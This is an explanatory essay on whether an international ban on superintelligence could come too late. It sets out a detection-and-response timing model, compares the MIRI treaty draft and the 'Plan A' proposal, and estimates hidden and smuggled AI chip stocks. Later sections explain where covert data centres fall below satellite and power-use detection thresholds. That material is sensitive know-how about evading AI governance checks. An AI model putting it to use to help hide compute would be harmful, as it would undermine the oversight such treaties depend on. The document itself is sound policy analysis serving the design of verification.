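# AI projects that a ban would reach too late

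## What it means for a rule to arrive too late

Proposals to restrict the most powerful artificial intelligence range from licensing developers to a worldwide halt on work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. When any such rule takes effect, AI projects will already exist, a few of them perhaps in secret, and more may start afterwards, in breach of the rule or in countries that never accepted it. The rule will have arrived too late if one of these projects produces a catastrophic result before anybody can stop it. Some people conclude from this risk that governments should act soon, others that a ban would fail whenever it came.

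Laws often arrive late and usually still help. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, came after decades of emissions and still did a great deal of good, because every tonne kept out of the air prevented some damage. A rule against superintelligence may not work this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty on the subject in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the claim that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. It adds that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and treats this as high enough to justify a halt. If the danger is real, a single project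 that succeeded could cancel everything the rule achieved elsewhere.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) describe the hypothesis of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI programs that can replace humans in almost every field, including AI research, greatly speed up technical progress by designing their successors. If this hypothesis is right, the last stretch of a project could be far shorter than one would expect from its earlier progress.

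### What a project needs, and how others can check it

A frontier AI project, one that works near the limit of what current systems can do, needs chips, algorithms, data and skilled people. Its central activity is training, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the billions of internal numbers in a model until it performs well. Algorithms are the methods that determine how much capability a given amount of computing produces. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance these methods.

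Chips are much harder to hide than algorithms or data. A researcher can remember an algorithm and send a dataset across a border unseen, but large numbers of chips fill buildings and draw a great deal of power. Only a few firms can make them. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces them on machines only ASML knows how to build. People who want to regulate AI therefore focus on hardware.

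A training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A stock of chips is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a thousand of them running at 40 per cent of that speed for a month would perform about 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about four times that many. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

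Limits on training don't stop anyone from running a dangerous model that already exists. Scher and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for halting early. They argue that once such a model existed, governments would have to control the everyday use of chips as well as training, which would take more invasive measures.

Verification is how parties check that others keep the rule. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres do what their owners declare. Somebody also has to establish that there are no undeclared ones, which is harder because it comes close to proving a negative. Enforcement means the measures that stop or punish a known violation, from diplomatic pressure and sanctions up to force in the extreme case. If a country expels the inspectors and starts training openly, others know about the violation but may still fail to stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge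 that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones.

### Who might get through

The easiest actor to find is a declared project that is already running, such as a company with published models and data centres visible from the road. Detecting it takes no time, but it is unclear whether its government will order it to stop and whether the project will obey.

Nobody can give such an order to a hidden project already running. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but that this might change as governments came to appreciate the strategic value of superintelligence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* suggests that private developers might also stay underground long enough to escape capture, though better government surveillance would make this less likely.

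A defector is a party that accepts the agreement and later breaks it, either in secret or by breakout, which means withdrawing openly and then rushing to the forbidden result. The danger of breakout depends on what the agreement has let the defector keep. Scher and colleagues concede that if AI chips still exist, a country that decided to flout the treaty might build superintelligence quickly. If the world had decommissioned its chips and the factories that make them, the same country might need a decade or more. They still choose the more permissive arrangement because it lets people keep using existing AI, and they trust strong verification and political will to offset the added risk.

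Outsiders are states and private groups that never accepted the rule and so violate nothing by ignoring it. How long they take to catch up depends on how far behind they start. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years, until the next closest actor caught up. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the present frontier, and nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a private developer can also become an outsider by moving to a "safe haven" country, although other countries might well prevent this.

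### A simple timing model

Whether others can still stop a project depends on three durations. Let R be the time the project still needs when the rule takes effect. D is the detection time, from the start of the violation until others have convincing evidence of it. E is the response time, from convincing evidence to an action that stops the project. The project is out of reach when

R < D + E.

Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden project needs 18 more months when a rule takes effect, that foreign intelligence services take 12 months to assemble convincing evidence, and that governments take another 9 to agree on a response and carry it out. They would be ready to stop the project in month 21, three months after it had finished. If the rule had taken effect six months earlier, the project would have had 24 months to go, and governments could have stopped it three months before it finished,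 even if everyone worked at the same pace.

The comparison assumes that D and E stay the same if the rule takes effect earlier, but they may change. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on a proposed deal between the United States and China, Scott Alexander reports that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. Inspectors under a very early rule might have to work without it. In the example, an extra three months of detection time would use up all the margin gained from the earlier date.

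Governments can also shorten D and E without banning anything, by building the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work before they decide to use them. MIRI's research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls these means an "Off Switch". The agenda also considers a world in which great powers hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and reaches a condition similar to the inequality above: gaining visibility into a rival's project and gaining the capacity to sabotage it must each take less time than the rival needs to reach a decisive advantage. Adding the two times together gives a stricter test. If a state needs 12 months to see an 18-month project and another 9 to act, each step is shorter than the project, but the state acts after 21 months, 3 months too late.

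The inequality takes a slightly different form for each kind of actor.

| Actor | When its clock starts | Out of reach when |
|---|---|---|
| Declared project already running | The day the rule takes effect | R < E |
| Hidden project already running | The day the rule takes effect | R < D + E |
| Defector, in secret | The day it first breaks the rule | R < D + E |
| Defector, by open breakout | The day it begins the forbidden work | R < E |
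| Outsider | The day the rule takes effect for everyone else | R < E if its work is in plain view, otherwise R < D + E |

For a defector, R has to mean the time it needs after it defects, so the date of the rule matters only indirectly. An early rule may still help by leaving the defector with fewer chips and weaker models when it defects.

R can grow or shrink, though the model treats it as a simple countdown. A rule can lengthen R by cutting off supplies. If the 18-month project needed computing power above all, and the rule took away half of its chips, it would need something like 36 months. Concealment probably also slows a project down, since a hidden project cannot hire or build freely. But R can shrink if better algorithms leak to the project from honest researchers, or if AI that can do research speeds up the remaining work.

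No one knows R in advance either. Scher and colleagues, writing in 2025, cited independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. That five-year spread is ten times as wide as the six months that decide the example. In practice, one has to estimate the probability that R is smaller than D + E. Other things being equal, an earlier rule lowers that probability, but no date brings it to zero.

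### The argument in five premises

Set out as premises, the argument that a ban could come too late runs as follows.

1. Some actors will hold resources outside the rule when it begins.
2. At least one of them could stay hidden long enough.
3. It could reach a catastrophic result with what it has.
4. Nobody could undo that result.
5. Even if others knew about a project, they might be unable to stop it.

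The conclusion needs premises 1 to 4 for hidden projects and premises 3 to 5 for known ones, since people running a project that nobody can stop have no reason to hide it. Real cases may mix the two routes. The illustrative project above stays hidden for only 12 of its 18 months and succeeds because the response is slow. Both routes require the claim that nobody could undo the result, which distinguishes this case from that of the ozone layer. If the result could be undone, a late rule would only be worse than an early one.

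Every premise on a route has to hold, so the conclusion is less likely than any single premise. Four independent premises, each with a 70 per cent chance of holding, would all hold only 24 per cent of the time. But a ban has to stop every project, so the argument needs only one to get through. If ten independent projects each had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40 per cent. Both figures are only illustrative, and the independence they assume is doubtful, because an intelligence service good enough to find one hidden project will probably find others. They do show why two people can agree that any given secret project would probably fail and still disagree about whether a ban would hold.

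### Earlier versions of the worry

The argument predates today's AI systems. Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, called in Wired (2000) for the "relinquishment" of dangerous lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared an arms race above all, because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun, and he thought the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching". His main precedent was the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, which began out of fear that Germany would build one. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists felt that the work should perhaps stop, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led them, argued for continuing. Joy thinks the project more likely continued because of momentum, as the first test was close. The government ran the project itself, so it could have ended the work with an order, without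 having to detect it first.

Joy also observed that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining, and that anyone can copy them. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Kurzweil (2000) used much the same fact to argue against him. If governments made researchers abandon broad areas of technology, he replied, development would continue underground, and the least responsible practitioners, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He did accept narrower limits, like a commitment by nanotechnologists not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. So the two men disagreed more about how broad a ban should be than about whether anything should be off limits.

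Kurzweil's objection is strongest where the forbidden work needs little equipment. Frontier AI still needs thousands of chips, which makes it more like uranium than Joy's comparison suggests, and the current proposals depend on this need. If it fell far enough, the objection would regain much of its strength.

Shulman (2009) brought the dispute to AI in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. By then, several writers had called for regulation to slow progress towards generally intelligent software. Critics replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and sometimes cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman asked how such software differs from nuclear weapons, a question that anyone who argues from the nuclear record still has to answer.

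### Two proposals

No government has adopted either of the two most detailed plans for an international limit. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the first in November 2025. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using today's AI. The parties would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, and track new chips from the factory onwards. They would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would look for violations through short-notice inspections, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services.

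A party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, and according to MIRI the others could use that time to make sure it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence. In the timing model, the notice period lets the others start responding before the defector begins its attempt, but only if the defector is willing to give notice.

Scher and colleagues believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. They name countries outside the agreement and covert state-backed efforts within it as threats. They also warn that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that somebody is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. Enough suspicion of a covert project might therefore end the treaty, even if no such project existed.

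The other plan is *AI 2040*, or "Plan A", released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo that had earlier published the scenario AI 2027. It describes a future in which governments act well, and the group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's central demand, a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China.

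Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can audit. They then let AI advance under a cap on capabilities that both raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause AI at about the level of the most gifted humans and spend years using those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the long delay is also meant to keep the whole process reversible.

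MIRI's drafters want a halt that can last until the alignment problem is solved. Plan A treats going too slowly as a danger, partly because the agreement may collapse, as arms control treaties have, and partly because of hidden projects. Alexander reports the plan's estimate that a rival who had concealed about 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. So R for a hidden project also limits how long the honest parties have to get what they want from the delay.

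Plan A also lets the honest projects' computing power grow while it holds back progress in algorithms. One defence of this choice, made in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project, is that algorithms spread to covert projects and chips do not. The post records an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because their owners could quickly turn them to the forbidden research if the agreement broke down. A measure that leaves hidden projects further behind therefore also makes an open breakout more dangerous. Others doubt that Plan A goes far enough on algorithms. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted legal penalties for spreading new AI research, arguing that limits on giant data centres would not help once somebody had published a much more efficient method. Someone from the Plan A side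 replied that they were open to something stricter if the political will appeared, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

In the story, the deal begins one year before the "automated coder", the planners' term for AI that can do an AI company's coding without humans. A respondent under *Additional research for Plan A*, who writes as one of the team, thinks covert projects look manageable with that starting date and that a significantly earlier one would be better still. The respondent thinks they become "much more worrying" if the deal begins once the automated coder exists, but also expects a deal to be politically easier later, when AI has had larger effects on the world. If that is right, the will to stop these projects will grow while R is falling.

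## What can be hidden before a rule takes effect

Chip owners would almost certainly know about an international limit on AI months in advance, because governments would have to negotiate it, sign it and agree on a date by which every party must declare its chips. A government that wanted to continue or start a secret project could use that time to move chips, copies of models and staff out of inspectors' reach. Its first declaration would then be false. Other developers might hurry to finish their training runs before the deadline, which is a separate problem.

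The declarations chip owners make when the agreement begins matter more than any later ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, expect most existing chips to come under control through these declarations. Inspectors then have to search for whatever the owners left out. If the parties also track every new chip from the factory to its destination, no more chips can be diverted, and the search has to succeed only once. From then on a hidden stock can only shrink as chips wear out, although the member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team who makes this point knows of no good estimate of how long they last. Premise 1, that some actors will hold resources outside the rule when it begins, therefore depends mostly on what happens in the year or two before.

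A party with no plans to build superintelligence may still keep a reserve of chips as insurance, because it suspects the other side of doing the same. Each reserve then helps to justify the other. Private owners have a simpler motive to hold chips back, since a ban might make them worthless. One commenter on MIRI's draft treaty expected a ban to leave the world full of useless chips that drug cartels could pick up. Someone from the MIRI side replied that the draft lets people keep running today's models on monitored chips, so a strong legal market would remain. A harsher rule that left honest owners no legal use for their chips would presumably push more of them towards buyers who asked for no paperwork.

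Copies of models are much easier to hide. A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are stored as a computer file. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company can hand over the file and keep a copy, and an inspector who watches someone delete one copy can't tell whether others exist. States may also acquire models they didn't train. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) argued that China used to have little reason to steal AI but now has more, because the leading models give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. He said China may want to take weights, algorithms, chips, and the tacit knowledge needed for training. It is hard to see how any declaration could settle whether hidden copies exist. But people who hold a copy still need chips to run it, and many more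 to build something better from it.

Skilled people are the hardest of the three to set aside secretly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only several hundred researchers are critical to progress at the frontier. If a few dozen of those researchers disappeared from public view in the year before a deal, foreign intelligence services would probably notice. The MIRI researcher guesses that frontier algorithms would advance at perhaps a third of their present rate without the 500 best people, but calls this an uncertain gut estimate. A hidden project without well-known researchers might be slow for that reason alone, at least until AI can do the research itself.

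### Estimates of the hidden stock

Chips are the part of the problem that people have tried to quantify. The AI Futures Project has estimated how many China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began one year before the deal that Plan A describes. Assuming that China diverts the chips competently and the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, the group's 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal.

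A reader who discussed this estimate with the group on a forum gives its median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This looks consistent with the percentages. According to someone who answered questions about the scenario, its world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If the deal begins around then, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, and its midpoint is 1.5 million, or 0.75 per cent of the total. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has less, about 500,000.

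It is not entirely clear whether the median accounts for detection. A respondent on the forum said that it does not yet, and the reader objected that the estimate already requires China to avoid unambiguous evidence. Both can be right if the estimate covers the period when China moves the chips but not the chance that somebody finds the project later. A diversion could also count as a success in this estimate even if American officials strongly suspected it, because strong suspicion is not unambiguous evidence.

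*Introducing Plan A* says that a rival might conceal 1.5 per cent of chips, which is just above the interval's upper end. Alexander writes that investigators could trace the chips outside the largest data centres through the customer records of firms such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Despite the precision of the 1.5 per cent figure, the AI Futures Project reports that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing and remain substantially uncertain.

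The MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the agreement, but says nobody knows the real number. The estimate covers chips that owners hide before the agreement and ordinary processors, such as those in gaming computers, that someone might pool for AI work. The researcher thinks the pooling would be easy to detect.

The AI Futures Project's median is three times the top of the MIRI range, but much of the gap comes from when each source assumes the agreement would begin. The MIRI researcher was writing about one that might begin soon. Figures in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, imply that the world held about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The MIRI range is roughly 0.05 to 2.3 per cent of that stock. The two sources therefore expect a similar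 share of the world's chips to escape, and differ mainly in how many chips they think the world will have.

They also count different things. The AI Futures Project considers one deliberate effort by one capable state with a year's head start, whereas the MIRI researcher counts everything that anyone keeps out of the system. Both assume a strict regime in which nearly all AI chips sit in monitored facilities. If a treaty relied on unverified declarations, much more would probably stay hidden.

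If the share of chips that escapes stays about the same, a later rule leaves a larger hidden stock. One per cent of the chips at the end of 2025 was about 220,000 H100-equivalents, while one per cent of the stock that the AI Futures Project imagines for the start of 2029 would be 2 million. The planners could partly offset this by getting better at tracking chips in the meantime, but they would have to cut the escaping share to about a ninth of its earlier level to keep the hidden stock from growing.

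Phones and home computers probably add little to any of these totals. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training a single frontier model on such devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply. According to the essay, the Chinese government might just conceivably enlist that many, but it couldn't do so in secret. The largest training run so far to use scattered machines reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than consumer devices.

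### Chips with no known owner

Another approach is to subtract the chips whose owners are known from the total number that exist. Epoch AI has done much of this work from public information. In the edition that Koopmanschap and Barten use, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78 per cent) to the company that owns them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

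Most companies have no duty to publish how many chips they own, so the 4.5 million should not be read as a hidden stock. In public data, a small cloud provider that never mentions its hardware looks the same as a secret laboratory. An inspectorate with the power to demand sales records could presumably identify many of these owners within weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

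The bound is weaker than it looks, because a chip with a known owner can still go missing. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which was never meant to include small sites, covers facilities that house only 15 per cent of the world's chips. For most chips, the public knows at best who bought them, with no confirmation of which building they are in. A government could also order a well-known company to give up some of its chips before the declarations fell due. Those chips would come out of the 15.7 million, where nobody was looking for missing chips. The million is therefore a fair estimate of how many chips are unaccounted for today, but it doesn't include those a determined state could hide during a year of negotiations.

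### Smuggling to China as a test

The trade in restricted chips is the closest thing to a real test. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but buyers there have kept obtaining them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (a 90 per cent interval), with a median of 660,000. That median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow.

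Epoch AI's researchers estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, they collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025 about chips that had gone missing or left legal channels, which added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for unnoticed smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers in restricted chips (which they assumed was between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (from about 200 to 12,000). After they added an allowance for chips bought without a dealer, this estimate came to about 700,000.

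The first calculation depends heavily on its allowance for unnoticed smuggling. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really did reach China, and investigators and journalists notice a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 520,000. If they notice a tenth, it is 1.3 million, and if they notice 80 per cent, it is only about 160,000. Epoch AI settles on a median of roughly a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25 and 33 per cent. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drugs, since catching one repeat offender exposes the earlier shipments too. This is reasonable, but the estimate still relies on data about other crimes. The study also gives two different ranges for the rate, 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

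Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, though the indictment explicitly claims only that servers worth $510 million reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The location of the other 50,000, if they are missing at all, is not public. Courts had not yet tested most of these allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate, and its model allows for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips went to China.

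The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, though both rely on a few of the same press reports. Averaging them also produced a narrower interval than either method gave alone. Other public estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI adopted some of its assumptions about dealers, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

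Investigators who look for individual chips find far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, the purchases and shipments together come to around 500 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, which is surely right, since it covered only six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents. The findings are better evidence of who is buying. Most of the institutions have ties to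 the Chinese government and the defence industry. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on thousands of procurement documents from the Chinese military, likewise concludes that the armed forces are acquiring advanced American chips.

The table compares the smuggling estimate with the others, each as an approximate share of the world's chips at the relevant date.

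| Source | What it counts | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Chips China could divert, starting a year before a deal | 200,000 to 2.8 million, if the deal begins around 2029 | 0.1 to 1.4% |
| MIRI researcher | All chips that would escape monitoring | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05 to 2.3% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips whose owners nobody could trace | Around 1 million | 5% |
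| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.3 to 7% |

A Chinese government that joined an agreement in good faith could find and declare most of the chips smuggled into the country. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, dealers look openly for customers, and many of the chips presumably run in ordinary commercial data centres. But if the government chose not to declare them, the seller's records would not expose the omission, because they name somebody else as the customer. Epoch AI's median estimate for these chips alone is larger than the highest number in the MIRI researcher's guess.

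Export controls are far looser than anything MIRI or the AI Futures Project proposes. The United States enforces them without China's cooperation and relies heavily on exporters to find out where their products end up. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), gaps in enforcement remain even though exporters must already trace their customers down the supply chain, and closing them would take stronger and more consistent checks on intermediaries. Under either proposal, China would be a party and would have to cooperate with inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips from the factory would work today, because so few factories can make them that the parties could halt production if they had to.

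This reply seems right for chips made after the rule takes effect. It is much weaker for chips that already exist, because a government preparing to cheat would move them before the rule began, under today's looser controls. At Epoch AI's median detection rate, about three-quarters of the smuggled chips never came to public notice. That would be some 500,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over 2 per cent of the world stock, which is more than the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. The comparison is rough, because the smuggling took place over more than a year and intelligence agencies may know of cases that the public does not. Still, it suggests that the group's interval depends on the United States tightening its controls well before the deal, as Plan A's policies would require.

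Some of that tightening needs no treaty. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US Commerce Department's export control bureau keep its ability to track sales of American chips and that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power. A reliable list of who bought which chips this year would help inspectors check a declaration made several years from now, and nobody could falsify it later by moving the hardware. The list would cover only American chips. Huawei designs AI chips in China and SMIC manufactures them there, so the sales records for those chips are held by companies that answer to the government whose declaration the inspectors would be checking.

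## Detecting a secret project after a ban

Once owners have declared their chips, inspectors know where most of the world's AI computing power is and must look for the rest. Premise 2 of the argument is that at least one project could escape this search for long enough to succeed. Whether a project could do so depends mainly on how large its sites are and how many years it needs.

### Three tasks

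Koopmanschap and Barten divide policing an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips compliant, tracking new chips into monitored buildings, and finding the chips that remain outside. For each task, they examine what happens as a violation requires less computing power. They call the amount of computing power at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

There is no obvious point at which lowering a ban's limit would make it impossible to keep monitored chips compliant. Inspectors can watch a known data centre with tamper-proof cameras, measure its power use and network traffic, and re-run some of the work its owner declares. If they still have doubts, somebody can cut the power to the whole building. This is crude, but it works as well on a hundred chips as on a hundred thousand. A lower limit does make enforcement more expensive, because more owners could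 then break the rule.

Tracking new chips also still works fairly well. Few factories make the chips, only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the fast memory they need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. One might become feasible if much simpler chips were enough to violate the ban, but they point out that the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

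The search for hidden chips fails first, because a smaller site gives off weaker signals and resembles more ordinary buildings. Yet when Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, they found that the proposals focused more on chips inside the system than on finding those outside it. They don't conclude that researchers should all switch to the search, since progress there may be harder.

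How small a site inspectors need to find depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals set strict limits on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. A hundred H100s would pass the lowest limit in just under ten months. A very strict treaty may therefore forbid training runs that nobody has a realistic chance of detecting. Some of those violations would do little harm in themselves, since developers have already published models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

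### What a site looks like from outside

A search can start with satellites, because a government can use them to photograph another country without its permission. Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment, which distinguishes it from a warehouse. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits on roughly 2,000 square metres. A site that size usually has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore suspicious.

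A site a tenth of that size, with 1,000 H100-equivalents, doesn't need cooling towers because it can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning, and nothing on the outside distinguishes it. Aircraft can take sharper pictures from better angles, but the pictures still show only the exterior, and a state can close its airspace.

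A secret data centre would also be hard to identify from electricity records. Data centres draw power day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much less after dark. But smelters, paper mills, cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. An electricity company could see a steady load of 10 MW but could not tell from it what the customer was doing. At 100 kW, the site would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. The searchers would also need the electricity company to share its records, which a government hiding the site would presumably prevent.

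The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's results by size. The power figure for the largest site assumes one kilowatt per chip, as the others do.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | If nobody hides it | If somebody deliberately hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but searchers cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Searchers cannot rule it out |
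| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive cooling or power use | No distinctive cooling or power use |

The line at 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from one small test. In 2025 the AI researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real boundary for this method could lie anywhere in that range, which corresponds to roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

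A perfect score on a small sample is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If a program finds 20 sites out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The United States has several million commercial buildings, so a program that raised false alarms on one in a thousand would send inspectors to several thousand innocent addresses. Inspectors could probably cope if they were looking only for large sites, because they could first rule out most buildings as too small. In a search for small sites, they would have to keep nearly all the buildings on the list.

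Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that smaller sites are undetectable, since intelligence agencies may have methods the public doesn't know about. They also say that they have not investigated deliberate hiding enough, and they leave gaming chips and other ordinary processors out of their study. The right-hand column of the table is therefore mostly judgement. It also matters most for premise 2, because a government that meant to break a treaty it had signed would be unlikely to leave its cooling towers in view.

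Sites under the 10 MW line will also be able to do more computing as chips improve. Cooling and power reveal how much electricity a site uses, but the danger depends on how much computing it does. If a new generation of chips did twice as much work per watt, a site just under 10 MW could escape notice with nearly 20,000 H100-equivalents, twice as many as before.

Even so, these results suggest that the largest hidden stocks would be hard to use. At a kilowatt each, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the AI Futures Project's median estimate would draw 1,500 MW, more than a typical nuclear reactor supplies. Spread over sites of 10,000, they would need 150 buildings. If each building independently had a 2 per cent chance of being discovered in a given year, searchers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within a year. The true chance is lower, because more efficient chips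 would need fewer buildings and whoever hid one site well would probably hide the others well too. But 10,000 H100-equivalents, the bottom of the MIRI researcher's range, would fit in a single building.

A single project can also train a model across several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in this technique to let many data centres act as one, and they warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones. For this reason among others, they would rather track chips than rely on detecting secret data centres. Tracking does little, however, to find chips that owners kept out of the first count.

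### What people might reveal

Staff may also reveal a secret project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the people whom developers publicly credited with work on three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice something, such as data centre builders and maintenance crews.

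A secret project with more members is much more likely to be reported, if they decide independently. Suppose that each member has a one in a thousand chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 5 per cent with 50 members, 25 per cent with 287 and 71 per cent with 1,254. But a government can choose people it trusts, watch them and threaten their families, which may make each member's chance of reporting far lower.

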